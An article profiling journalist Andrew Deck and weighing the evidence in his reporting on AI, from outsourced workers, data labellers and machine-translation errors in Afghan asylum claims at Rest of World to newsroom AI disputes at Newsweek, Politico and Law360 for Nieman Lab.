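# Andrew Deck: his career and reporting on AI, from Rest of World to Nieman Lab

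## Education, early reporting and the move to Nieman Lab

Andrew Deck is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence in the news business for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the future of journalism. He moved there in March 2024 from Rest of World, a nonprofit that reports on technology outside the West. At Rest of World he wrote first about social media and later about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Ryan Howzell, who interviewed him in September 2025 for the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Nieman Lab’s Andrew Deck Has Been Tracking AI Use*, counted him among "a small group" who work specifically on AI in journalism and media.

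### Brown University and Tokyo

Deck graduated from Brown University, according to *Rest of World’s Deck joins Nieman Reports*, a short notice by Chris Roush (2024) for the trade site Talking Biz News. Roush doesn't give a year or field of study, and Deck's staff biography at Nieman Lab doesn't mention his education, so it is unclear whether he studied journalism or a technical subject.

Deck very probably wrote about the arts for Brown's student newspaper, though only the name and the university link him to the articles. The Brown Daily Herald's *Andrew Deck* includes reviews of a Feydeau farce, a student dance show and the film *The End of the Tour*. It also includes reports on two local events, a panel on an exhibition by American Muslim artists at Providence City Hall and an evening of poetry by trans artists. The poetry evening came with a lecture on digital language arts, which is the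 closest any of the pieces comes to technology.

Deck began his professional career in Japan. According to Nieman Lab's biography, he contributed to English-language publications there, including *The Japan Times*, and worked as an assistant editor at *Metropolis*, a Tokyo magazine. In *Andrew Deck*, an undated biography on the Japan travel site Voyapon, he described himself as a freelancer as well as an editor. He wrote it during his time at *Metropolis* and listed work for *Popular Mechanics*, Dell's site Power More, and *The College Hill Independent*, a student weekly in Providence.

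Voyapon has 33 articles under Deck's byline. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government sponsored at least one of them, a guide to the city's two famous towers and nearby temples. This was commercial travel writing, unlike his later reporting on companies.

None of these sources dates the Tokyo jobs, but they suggest a partial order. The Voyapon biography mentions the student weekly but not *The Japan Times*, which suggests that he worked for the newspaper later. The *Metropolis* job presumably ended before September 2019, when Roush says Deck started at Rest of World.

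### Rest of World

Nieman Lab says Deck helped launch Rest of World in 2020, while Roush says he started there in 2019. The two accounts are compatible. Sophie Schmidt founded the publication in 2019 and has funded it since, according to Rest of World's *Our Supporters*, but the site launched in spring 2020, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Deck would have joined about half a year before the launch.

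*Rest of World* takes its name from a corporate catch-all for people and markets outside the wealthy Western countries, which the founders adopted as a reproach. In its Idealist listing, the publication says the phrase captures "a casual disregard for billions of people". It aims to correct this by reporting on the ground in places that technology coverage usually skips. Columbia Journalism Review reported that *Rest of World* had 22 full-time editorial staff by 2023.

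Rest of World, which covers technology, gets most of its budget from Schmidt, whose father, Eric, is a billionaire and former chairman and chief executive of Google. Foundations have added smaller sums. The Ford Foundation gave $200,000 in March 2023 for a one-year fellowship in reporting on technology and labour, then $500,000 in August 2024 for more stories on the same theme. Rest of World says it alone chose the fellows. Deck was already a staff writer by then, and no source connects the grants with his stories. But the grants show that Rest of World also gave priority to a recurring theme of his 2023 AI reporting, the people who do the work behind a technology.

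### Platforms and internet culture before ChatGPT

Roush writes that Deck previously covered global social media companies, particularly trust and safety, the creator economy and internet culture in general. Trust and safety is the industry's term for a platform's efforts to keep fraud, abuse and harmful material off its service. In the creator economy, people earn a living from what they post online.

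Deck's best-documented story from those years is about what he called Factory TikTok. Louise Matsakis, a friend and former colleague, dates it to 2021 in her newsletter *You May Also Like*. Chinese factories had begun opening TikTok accounts and posting footage from their assembly lines. Millions of Western users watched teddy bears fill up with polyester, machines dip gardening gloves into hot liquid rubber, and testers check whether cheap cigarette lighters worked.

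Deck investigated whether TikTok clips that seemed to show factory workers filming their own jobs were really made by those workers. iPhone in Canada's *Here’s a Look at Chinese Content Farms Behind “TikTok Factory”* quotes him as saying that most were not. Employers ran Factory TikTok as marketing, producing "a constant stream of viral videos designed to sell products". He thought many of these employers might be under growing financial pressure.

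Part of his evidence came from the accounts themselves. A silicone factory's profile, for instance, linked to a page on AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, where shoppers could buy the fidget toys shown in its videos. He also noticed that the videos often showed workers' specialised skills but seldom focused much on them as people.

A sales link is good evidence of who controls one account but weaker evidence about a whole genre. Deck's wording left room for this, since he wrote of "hints" in "many" clips and called the phenomenon "primarily" a marketing scheme. Later events support his main point. Matsakis reports that hundreds more Chinese factories have since joined TikTok, which is hard to explain as a spontaneous hobby of their workers. But some of the newcomers make industrial equipment, which very few TikTok users are looking to buy. If those accounts are marketing too, they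 can't depend on selling to ordinary viewers as the fidget-toy account did.

Other newsletters also picked up Rest of World's work on the creator economy. In January 2022 The Hustle (2022) retold its story about stickers on Line, the most popular messaging app in Japan, Taiwan and Thailand. The stickers are manga-style cartoons that users send in place of words, with a wider cast of characters than emojis. Line drew its own when it launched in 2011, and the business took off in 2014, after the company let outside artists sell their designs to users in its marketplace. The Hustle credits Rest of World but names no reporter, so the story is an example of the coverage around Deck and can't be counted as his.

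### The turn to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sixteen months later, Roush wrote in his notice that Deck had "more recently" been covering large language models and generative AI. Deck's main stories on these subjects date from 2023. Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict and produce text. Because the models produce likely text and do not look facts up by default, they are prone to hallucination, which means presenting false statements, sources or quotations as fact.

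Deck approached AI through a subject he already knew, the people and places that technology companies tend to leave out of their own accounts. Some of his 2023 stories are about outsourced workers, often in lower-wage countries, who work for foreign clients or through contracting firms and may lose part of that work to chatbots. Others are about data workers, whom companies pay to write, label or rate the material used to train and correct AI systems. AI creates work for data workers, at least for a time, and the same person can belong to both groups.

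He also wrote about low-resource languages, which have little text online and so little material for training AI. Even a language with tens of millions of speakers can be low-resource, and those speakers may get poor answers from a chatbot.

### Nieman Lab

Roush announced on 4 March 2024 that Deck was joining Nieman Lab. The notice's headline mistakenly named Nieman Reports, but the Lab's staff list confirms that he joined the Lab. The two are easy to confuse because both belong to the Nieman Foundation for Journalism at Harvard, which has run fellowships for journalists since 1938. Nieman Reports is a digital publication where leading industry figures discuss ethics, values and innovation, according to the foundation's *About* page. Nieman Lab has a staff of reporters who write daily about developments in the news business.

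Joshua Benton, a former newspaper reporter, founded Nieman Lab in 2008, when the internet was undermining the business model that had funded newspapers. Its stated purpose is to help journalism "figure out its future in an Internet age". It looks for experiments, works out why they succeed or fail, and shares the good ones. It calls itself "fundamentally optimistic". In late 2024 it had an editorial team of seven, so one reporter's choice of stories largely determines what it publishes on a subject.

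*Newsweek is making generative AI a fixture in its newsroom* (Deck, 2024), published on 17 April, soon after he joined Nieman Lab, is about how news organisations use generative AI tools once they have them. Deck has continued to report on that subject. Much of his reporting examines editorial standards, which are a news organisation's rules on accuracy, sourcing, fairness and correction, and whether they cover text that no person wrote.

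His title varies by source. Nieman Lab's staff list in late 2024 had "AI staff writer", and Howzell used "AI staff reporter" in September 2025. *Andrew Deck* (2025), The Nation's author page for a book review he wrote that month, has "staff reporter". Nothing suggests that the job itself changed, and Nieman Lab's wording is the safest to use. He was still in the post in spring 2026, when the feed of Nieman Lab (2026) for 7 May carried his story about an AI tool that the news company Semafor used to condense its flagship conference into nine takeaways.

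The "AI" in Deck's title covers more than chatbots. He told Howzell that "not all AI is generative AI" and gave the example of object-detection models, which reporters can build to search satellite images for a particular kind of object. Data and investigative journalists used such machine-learning methods well before the current AI boom. They once needed to know a programming language such as Python or R, but now a reporter with no engineering background can often use these methods by instructing a chatbot.

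AI safety has never been Deck's formal assignment, though he has written and spoken about the harm AI does. The term means work on preventing AI systems from causing harm, and people who use it disagree about how much of that work should focus on a future catastrophe and how much on present harms.

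## Rest of World: AI, outsourced workers and neglected languages

Deck's 2023 reporting for Rest of World supports the claims that outsourced workers encountered generative AI before most other workers did and that AI served speakers of low-resource languages badly. Most of the evidence comes from interviews. It shows fairly well how people were harmed but is much less informative about the number of people harmed.

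Three of the five stories are certainly Deck's. Privacy International's *Generative AI changes offshore gig market* names him as the writer of the longest, about outsourced workers. In *Lost in Translation*, an episode of a foreign policy podcast, Laicie Heeley credits him with both stories about asylum seekers. The sites that relayed the other two, one about poets and one about ChatGPT's languages, didn't name a reporter, but these are very probably his too because they continue the same reporting.

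### Freelancers and the clients who hire them

Rest of World's *The Workers at the Frontlines of the AI Revolution* came out on 11 July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Its argument starts from how companies in rich countries outsource work. They hire freelancers abroad through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, often one commission at a time, so a client that wants to try an image generator instead can stop ordering without laying anyone off.

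Rest of World interviewed workers in several countries, including call centre operators in Manila, programmers in Lahore and designers in Cairo. Some were doing very well. Rehand Haider, a developer in Lahore, estimated that demand for his AI services had grown by two-thirds in six months, and Ali Zeeshan, a data scientist in Islamabad, said his commissions had tripled. Writers and illustrators had more to fear from competition on price. One Fiverr seller in Bangladesh offered 120 AI-written articles for $90, or 75 cents each. Uma Rani, an economist at the International Labour Organization, said that workers in developing countries were already undercutting one another before AI because they had no other way to get work.

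People who had lost every client and left Upwork would have been hard to find this way, so the interviews probably overrepresent those who adapted.

To show how freelancers used the tools, Rest of World paid four of them to each do one piece of work with AI and one without. Abisoye Otusanya-Azzan, a copywriter in Lagos, wrote a blog post about living room storage herself, then had ChatGPT outline and write another, which she edited. Jessica Tarriela, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, drafted an email invitation to a dinner, asked ChatGPT to polish it, and reversed some of its several dozen edits. The other two, an illustrator and a marketing designer, made pictures.

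This works as a demonstration but not as an experiment. "With AI" meant different things for different participants, since ChatGPT wrote a full draft for Otusanya-Azzan but only tidied up Tarriela's, and four people are too few to draw conclusions about freelancers in general. Tarriela said ChatGPT improved her writing but didn't save her time.

The illustrator, Santiago Bautista González, sold cartoon-style drawings on Fiverr from Guadalajara, Mexico, and made about $1,500 in a good month. In January 2023 his income fell by a third, and February was no better. When he looked for a reason, he saw that Fiverr had added a section for AI artists and guessed that this might be it. So he began selling images made with Midjourney, an AI image generator, at the same base price as his drawings, and got an order on the first day. The new service also made him more visible on the site, and orders for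 his hand-drawn work rose until he had "just too much work".

Bautista's case is weak evidence that AI takes work away, because he only guessed at the cause of the slump, and two bad months at the start of a year could have other explanations. The recovery is easier to link to AI, since it followed directly from the new service. But he was early to offer it, and he might have got less attention once thousands of other illustrators did too.

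Wu Dayu, the marketing designer, ran a studio in Shenzhen that made promotional images for online fashion shops. A catalogue of six outfits used to take at least a week and cost around $3,500, because it needed a model, a make-up artist, a photographer and a venue. In March 2023 Wu switched to AI. He took basic photos of the clothes on a mannequin or an employee, then used a customised version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to add a model and a background. Two people could now do the same job in a day for $140. In April he laid off 60% of his staff.

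That is the clearest job loss in the feature, but it isn't really a case of offshoring. Wu kept his business while his employees lost their jobs, and Rest of World describes his method as part of a trend in China's own e-commerce industry, not among firms with foreign clients.

### What 31,000 office workers expected

Rest of World also surveyed more than 31,000 employees in tech, finance and media through Blind, an app where people with verified employers post anonymously. Of these, 76% believed that generative AI would let their company cut costs, and 63% predicted that it would lead their company to hire fewer external contractors. Only 24% were even slightly concerned that it would make their own jobs redundant.

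The survey shows that employees at client companies expected the cuts to affect other people, but it can't measure what contractors lost. The largest share of respondents worked for big Silicon Valley firms such as Amazon and Microsoft, which buy outsourced work. They were making predictions, and many probably had no say in whether their company hired contractors. Even if the 63% were all correct, their answers wouldn't show how many contractors would lose work, or in which countries. Freelancers' earnings before and after ChatGPT's release would be much better evidence.

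It also weakens the idea that outsourced workers were the first to use generative AI. About 56% of respondents were already using it at work, so many well-paid staff in California were trying it at the same time as copywriters in Lagos. The freelancers differed mainly in having little protection if clients began to buy less of their work.

### Call centres

Deck also saw signs that AI threatened traditional outsourcing. Around 1.6 million people in the Philippines worked in business process outsourcing, which includes call centres, content moderation and IT support. Teleperformance, one of the largest companies in the industry, told investors that adding ChatGPT to its operators' scripts would shorten each call by almost 40%. It also estimated that AI could handle as much as 20% to 30% of its call volume by 2026.

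Mylene Cabalona, who leads an association of Filipino outsourcing workers, said she and her colleagues were bracing for layoffs. The association estimated that 54% of the country's outsourcing workers were in front-line call centre jobs, which handle the calls Teleperformance considered easiest to automate. But Deck also cited MIT and Stanford research on more than 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, which found that AI tools raised productivity by 14% overall and by 35% for new hires and the least productive agents.

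Deck quoted several sceptics. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the international union federation UNI Global Union, dismissed the industry's claims: "This is PR, this is not at the level of the workplace". She expected AI to reach the workplace later, and pointed out that Teleperformance's share price had dropped in the months before its announcement. Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, expected AI to create occupations as well as end them. Deck noted that forecasts in this field had a poor record. Over ten years, estimates of the share of workers at risk from automation had ranged from 9% to 54%, though researchers had largely used the same data.

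Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, argued that employers can use the threat of automation against workers without automating anything. A worker who fears replacement may not dare to ask for a raise or take a sick day. If she is right, the number of lost jobs doesn't measure all of the harm.

Deck concluded that the effect on outsourced workers would probably be "more nuanced than a sudden mass displacement". He wrote that most early adopters were using AI as a tool and not as a substitute for people.

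Even Teleperformance's estimate didn't necessarily imply mass layoffs. It was about calls, and a company can automate a quarter of its calls without losing a quarter of its staff if, for example, it wins new clients or the remaining calls take longer.

### Poets and journalists as data workers

AI also creates outsourced work. Rafael Grohmann, a researcher on digital labour in Brazil, told Rest of World in July 2023 that the future might hold "more workers filing into micro work projects", meaning data work split into small tasks. Such tasks usually pay little, but Rest of World's *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets* (September 2023) described an exception.

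Scale AI and Appen, two companies that supply training data to AI developers, were recruiting poets, novelists and people with humanities degrees. The recruits wrote original short stories to improve the literary quality of AI writing. Scale AI offered up to $50 an hour to expert poets, editors and creative writers in Japanese, compared with $13.98 for standard data workers in the same language. Standard data workers in Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India, could earn only $1.43.

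The gap between $50 and $1.43 reflects differences in both expertise and language. For Japanese, the top rate was about three and a half times as high for workers with literary expertise. For standard work, the rate was almost ten times as high in Japanese as in Telugu. Language and location therefore affected pay far more than literary expertise did.

A shortage of text in a language doesn't seem to explain the rates either. Quartz, which credited Rest of World with breaking the story, found that the task site Remotasks offered $15.50 an hour for creative writing in Catalan but at most $4.51 in Turkish. Turkish has many times more speakers, but most Catalan speakers live in Spain, where wages are higher. Companies were probably paying what each local labour market required, which would mean that speaking a neglected language gives workers little extra bargaining power.

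Deck reported on data workers again in February 2025, after he moved to Nieman Lab, and this time they were American journalists. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) is about Outlier, a gig platform that Scale AI owns. Outlier's recruiters had been approaching reporters on LinkedIn and through a university job portal. Deck interviewed several who had taken the work and one who had turned it down. He also found dozens of public job postings from training data companies that listed journalists as preferred candidates.

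Eliza Partika, a freelancer in California, usually worked in half-hour blocks. She read real, anonymised conversations between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT and rated the chatbot's answers against a set of criteria. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checked that it had the right tone and used the experience in the job description. If the question was about science, she looked up the answer. Developers can feed ratings like hers back into a model to improve it, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. All the Outlier workers Deck interviewed said the job involved a lot of fact-checking, including catching hallucinations.

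Most of Partika's projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. Carla McCanna, who had just finished a master's in journalism, earned about $35 and worked nearly full time. These rates were far above what Telugu speakers could get in 2023, but the work had some of the same drawbacks. Cory Clark, a Philadelphia reporter and photojournalist who had stopped seeking freelance assignments, ran out of projects one summer and had to find another part-time job. Workers had accused Outlier of not paying them for hours they had logged, and some had sued Scale AI over the psychological toll of the material they had to review.

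Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Kansas, rejected Outlier's offer and posted the recruiter's message on Twitter, with a joke about being paid to make her own job obsolete. In Deck's account, the others took the work because journalism could no longer support them, not because AI had pushed them out. The news industry had cut nearly 5,000 American jobs in 2024, and freelance assignments were becoming scarce. The story is persuasive about why journalists took the work, but it relies on a handful of interviews and gives no estimate of how many did.

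### How "I" became "we"

Deck's best-known example of a language failure comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). A woman who spoke Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, had fled the country and applied for asylum in the United States. In her first interviews she said that she had gone through an event alone, but her written application seemed to show that other people were with her. A judge treated the discrepancy as grounds to reject her claim.

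Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators, then reviewed the documents and found the cause. A translation program had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement. This sort of error is dangerous because the translated sentence would have looked normal to someone who read only English. Nobody would think to check it until it contradicted something else she had said, and by then it looked like evidence that she was lying.

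Deck relied on Mirkhail's account, dated her discovery to 2020 and didn't name the program. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions a rejected claim "in the past year", which may be a different case or a less precise account of the same one. Either way, the mechanism is believable because asylum officials compare an applicant's statements for consistency.

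Muhammed Yaseen, another translator at Respond, told Deck that if people relied on machines, he was "expecting at least 40%" of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. Yaseen had tested some tools and found that they failed on military ranks and on words for certain relatives in dialects of Dari, Afghanistan's other main language, but he hadn't measured an error rate.

The figure was soon reported with a different meaning. Taipei Times (2023) reported in September that a translator at the group estimated machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. That is a claim about past cases, and a problem in a case is much less serious than a wrong decision. Neither version gives a rate for the asylum system as a whole.

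It was also unclear how much the US government used machine translation. Deck cited a 2019 ProPublica report that immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting asylum applicants' social media accounts. He also found that three large translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertised machine translation, though he noted that each agency decides whether to use it. Another contractor, The Big Word, had emailed a refugee charity to promote its system. This evidence shows that the tools were available and that officials used at least one of them, but not that machine translation determined the outcome of many asylum claims.

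Several of the critics of machine translation in Deck's reporting worked for groups that supply human translators, so they knew its errors at first hand but also had a stake in the argument. The best argument for machine translation was the shortage of human translators. Requests for Afghan languages at Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, rose fourfold in 2022, and without machine translation some of those refugees might have had no translation at all. Even so, Tarjimly's chief operations officer said that using machine output without human review would be irresponsible.

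In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), Deck said that government agencies and aid organisations should examine these tools more closely, because the companies selling them were competing for lucrative contracts and couldn't be relied on to police themselves.

He also wrote *Seeking Asylum at the U.S.-Mexico Border? You'd Better Speak English or Spanish*. The title fairly describes CBP One, the government's app for asylum seekers, who used it to book appointments with border officials. From May 2023 until the end of the Biden administration, the app was the main way for them to enter the country at official crossings, according to the American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025).

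The app's only other language was Haitian Creole, and the translation was poor. Respond Crisis Translation's *CBP One’s obscene language errors create more barriers for asylum seekers* cites the agency's own name, Customs and Border Protection, in which "customs" was translated as the Creole word for traditions. Asylum seekers faced this language barrier before they had made a claim that a judge could reject. Better translation software would have fixed the Creole, but to help Pashto or Turkish speakers, the government would also have had to add their languages.

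### ChatGPT's languages and the gap since 2023

By autumn 2023, chatbots were showing the same weakness. Rest of World's *We tested ChatGPT in Bengali, Kurdish, and Tamil. It failed* (2023) reported made-up words, illogical answers and translation errors, and found similar trouble in languages such as Swahili, Urdu and Tigrinya. ChatGPT couldn't write legible poetry in Tamil, which has a rich literary tradition. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did better but still struggled with complex tasks in Bengali.

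Researchers who spoke to Rest of World accepted that the shortage of training text extended beyond OpenAI but thought it did not fully excuse the company. They argued that OpenAI should pay to close the gap because it was making money from ChatGPT and marketing it as able to translate. OpenAI said it was working on other languages but gave no specifics.

A test like this can show that a chatbot makes certain kinds of mistake, but not how often. OpenAI has also replaced the models several times since Rest of World tested them, so the examples are evidence about chatbots in 2023, not current ones.

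Since then, translation tools have become available in many more languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looks at the 35 languages in TICO-19, a set of texts that researchers compiled during the Covid-19 pandemic to test machine translation. Many of those languages, including Dari and Kurdish, had no commercial translation system at the time, but 34 of the 35 now do.

That is a large change in availability, but a language counts as covered whether its translations are excellent or barely usable, and a doctor or an asylum lawyer needs to know which. Leila Lorenzo, Respond's policy director, raised a related problem on PBS in 2023. Google Translate then treated Dari as part of Persian, although people in Afghanistan and Iran speak differently, so a user who needed Dari could have got a translation that wasn't in Dari.

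Respond Crisis Translation hasn't softened its position. *Lost in AI mistranslation*, its project with the research group Taraaz, tested language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. In it, Respond writes that unsupervised machine translation is "wreaking havoc" in immigration and healthcare, and that asylum seekers often lose their cases over inconsistencies the software introduced, the problem Mirkhail described to Deck. Respond bases this on its own casework, and it mostly sees people who need help, so "often" may not hold for applicants in general.

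Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) argues that AI companies still give low priority to the millions of people who speak languages like Kurdish and Swahili, and may continue to do so for a long time. It discusses commercial incentives but doesn't measure how well current models perform. The growth in coverage since 2020 is evidence against its forecast of long neglect, because Google and Microsoft eventually built systems for nearly all the languages in the TICO-19 set. But those 35 languages are a small fraction of the world's, and researchers had chosen them as important in a pandemic. Languages not on such a list have probably gained less.

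## Nieman Lab: how newsrooms use AI and how AI uses the news

At Nieman Lab, Deck began to report on his own industry. Some of his stories cover how news organisations use generative AI, and others cover how the technology affects their work from outside. Some of his best material comes from disputes between journalists and their managers, because these produce contracts, petitions and transcripts that he can quote.

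### Newsweek's experiment

In September 2023, Newsweek changed its AI policy to let staff use AI for "writing, research, editing, and other core journalism functions", provided that journalists were involved at each step. Wired, by contrast, had promised never to publish text written or edited by AI. The argument over AI in journalism was intensifying, and late that year Sports Illustrated and Gizmodo were among the publications criticized for shoddy AI articles.

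Six months later, Deck found that staff didn't have to use the tools, but that the magazine was hiring for a breaking news desk whose reporters would have to. Its engineers had also built a tool that turned articles into 30- to 90-second videos. The tool wrote a script, found stock pictures and clips, and joined them together. A human editor then reviewed the script and finished editing the video.

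Deck compared statements from Newsweek's representatives. Jennifer Cunningham, the executive editor, told him that AI had written none of the magazine's published stories. A spokesperson later said that 5% of stories used AI tools for drafting, and that the most accepted use was by staff who spoke English as a second language. Deck also looked up old versions of the policy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Newsweek had originally required "three or more journalists" to handle work that used AI for core functions, but removed that line sometime after 2 March 2024.

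Deck also counted Newsweek's corrections, which rose from 21 in September 2023 to 54 in March 2024. Cunningham said that AI had not introduced any errors into published stories. The increase is poor evidence against her, since Newsweek may have published more or become more willing to correct itself, and Deck gave no monthly story totals. But outsiders couldn't check her claim, because Newsweek put the same general note about AI under almost every article and didn't mention in its corrections whether AI had contributed to the mistake.

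Some publishers have since gone much further. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check stories and to manage the workflow.

### Uses Deck considers sound

Deck isn't against AI in newsrooms. When the Ethics and Journalism Initiative asked him for an example of a more thoughtful way to introduce it, he chose Chalkbeat, an education news organisation. Chalkbeat uses a tool that transcribes public meetings and puts the transcripts in a database, which reporters can search by asking questions in ordinary language. One of its reporters in Michigan covers about a dozen school districts and can't attend all their meetings.

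For a story about President Trump's executive orders on trans students, Chalkbeat searched the transcripts for testimony from LGBTQ students. It found a student in a Michigan town, who then spoke on the record by phone. Deck liked that AI added to the reporter's work without replacing it. The phone call also made the method fairly safe, because the reporter could check the transcript with the student. But if the software garbles someone's testimony so badly that a search misses it, the reporter won't know to call them.

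His other examples come from his yearly interviews with Pulitzer Prize entrants who disclosed using AI. Among the 2025 entrants, he interviewed four finalists, who had mostly used older machine-learning methods, such as object detection, rather than generative AI. The interviews are useful evidence of what AI can contribute to ambitious investigations, but a few Pulitzer finalists can't represent ordinary newsrooms.

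### Politico and the meaning of "journalism"

Politico's dispute with its journalists was about whether the output of two AI tools had to meet the newsroom's editorial standards. Live Summaries covered events such as the 2024 Democratic National Convention as they happened. Capitol AI Report-Builder let subscribers to Politico Pro, a paid policy service, request reports on policy subjects, which a large language model wrote using Politico's archive. No editor saw these reports, and a notice warned that the information might not be accurate.

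The PEN Guild, which MediaPost's *AI Fail* says represents 250 Politico employees, filed a grievance under its contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, the contract required any AI used in newsgathering to follow Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. An arbitrator heard the case on 11 July 2025.

Deck obtained the transcript and reported management's case from its own testimony. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, quotes his account that management argued the tools were experimental and that its normal editorial standards did not cover them. Deck later explained that management did not consider Report-Builder's output journalism because Politico's product team had built the tool and no editor or reporter worked directly on its text. Management also reasoned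 that subscribers could read the warning and check the facts themselves.

This argument has some force for Report-Builder. Editors can't realistically read every report that subscribers generate on demand, so applying the usual rules might mean not offering the product. But the reports had headlines and cited articles by named Politico journalists, and people paid for them because they trusted Politico. Deck thought some newsroom leaders were using the distinction almost as a "loophole", and asked what a publication like Politico was for if it didn't check its content for accuracy.

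Management's argument is much weaker for Live Summaries, because Politico had put them near the top of its homepage, where readers would expect to find news.

In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union. According to NewsGuild's summary, he found that Politico had published Live Summaries without human editing and left them uncorrected despite factual errors and missing context. Report-Builder had made "glaring errors" and misinterpreted material in ways that would not have met newsroom standards. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, he also ruled that Politico had failed to give notice or let the workers bargain over the tools. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if speed mattered more than accuracy and accountability, but that AI as Politico had used it could not yet rival human work if those came first.

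The award gave the two sides sixty days to bargain, according to AI CERTs' *Politico AI Rollout Triggers Contract Violation Ruling*. After months of negotiations, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as the union announced in *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The union calls the ruling a landmark, but the arbitrator was interpreting one contract, so journalists whose contracts lack similar language couldn't use the ruling to stop a similar tool. Deck had been following these contracts since at least July 2024, when he wrote *Mashable, PC Mag, and Lifehacker win unprecedented AI protections*. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, reports that American journalists also launched a national campaign for AI safeguards, News Not Slop, around the time of the ruling.

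In February 2026 New York State Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic introduced the FAIR News Act, which would go further by putting AI rules for journalists into law. Unions support the bill, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), but it raises First Amendment questions. A law could protect journalists who have no union, but it would also involve the state in deciding how to edit the news.

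### Law360's bias detector

Politico's journalists objected that no human was checking AI output, while Law360, a legal news service that LexisNexis owns, used AI to check its journalists' work.

Law360 staff could at first choose whether to use a tool later called the "bias indicator". On 15 May 2025, editor-in-chief Anne Urda told the union that AI tools were now mandatory for all stories. Talking Biz News' *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool* quotes Deck's list of required uses, which included drafting headlines, tagging stories and "applying a neutral voice to copy". Every story had to go through the bias indicator before publication.

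According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2025), the tool ran on one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models and flagged wording that implied a systemic problem or an editorial judgement. Critics said it flattened analysis and mistook quotations from experts for bias. NYC CLC, a New York labour federation, similarly complained in *Take Action* that the tool often flagged quotations from court filings and failed to recognise common journalistic terms.

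The complaint about court filings is serious. A filing argues for one side, so an accurate quotation from it will usually be partisan. A reporter who softened the quotation to satisfy the tool would make the story less accurate.

More than 90% of the union signed a petition to make the tool "completely voluntary", according to beSpacific's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*. The union represented over 200 of the newsroom's 350 people. Signers argued that journalists should choose their own tools and that this one was unproven.

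Management said it wanted a neutral voice, which is reasonable for a service read by lawyers on both sides of a case. A second reading can also catch loaded wording that a reporter missed. But the union had reason to suspect another motive. Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories* repeats Deck's finding that the policy came after an executive accused the newsroom of biased coverage of the Trump administration.

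To defend the tool properly, Law360 would need to show that it found bias that independent readers also saw and didn't flag many fair sentences. Complaints about individual flags can't show how accurate the tool was, because people remember the silly ones.

Deck said he was shocked by the tip that led to the story because he had never seen a newsroom use such a tool. The NewsGuild, the parent of Law360's union, told him it hadn't seen one in any other newsroom it represented. Law360's use of a bias detector was therefore unusual when he reported it.

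### Automated fact-checking and disclosure

Deck had seen automated fact-checking more often, mostly in Europe. He mentioned two start-ups, Noah Wire Services and Open Mind, that automate aggregation, the rewriting of stories other outlets have published. Their software picks a story, drafts a new version, and checks its quotations against those in published articles. He found this "really concerning" because language models hallucinate, so the check could contain the same kind of error as the draft.

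His worry applies more to some checks than others. Simple text-matching software can compare a quotation with a published article, without a language model. Finding out whether the person really said those words is much harder. If the first outlet made up or misheard the quotation, a perfect match only confirms that the second outlet copied it correctly.

Human checking can also fail. Deck said that in August 2025 Wired retracted a story that a freelancer had fabricated with AI. The story had passed fact-checking and several rounds of editing. Wired's strict AI policy didn't help, because the magazine couldn't disclose AI use it didn't know about. Something similar had happened at Business Insider.

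Even when editors do know, Deck considers disclosure an ethical grey area. Surveys suggested that American readers reacted badly to learning that AI had played a part in a story, so newsrooms worried that a label would put people off sound reporting. Deck asked, without offering a rule, whether a publication should have to disclose AI that it used only for research if humans wrote and edited everything.

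His Newsweek story suggests a partial answer. Readers learn almost nothing about an article from a note that appears under nearly every one. Saying what AI did in each story would be more useful, and it would let readers treat a transcript search differently from an AI draft. But it could still put readers off, and honest publications would face more of that risk than those that said nothing.

### Deepfakes and the Wayback Machine

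News organisations have less control over how others use their work and their journalists' faces. In October 2025 Deck reported on advertisements that used deepfakes, or digital imitations, of broadcast journalists. Fraudsters value news presenters' faces because viewers already trust them.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. Reporters Without Borders' *Dealing with Deepfakes* (2026) found that deepfakes had targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. It says the most common kind uses a familiar face to scam people. The total includes other kinds of deepfake as well as fake advertisements.

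The same month, Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, reported a large gap in the public record of the news. They counted how often the Wayback Machine had saved the homepages of 100 major news sites. Gizmodo quotes their figures of 1.2 million snapshots between 1 January and 15 May 2025 and 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October, a fall of 87%.

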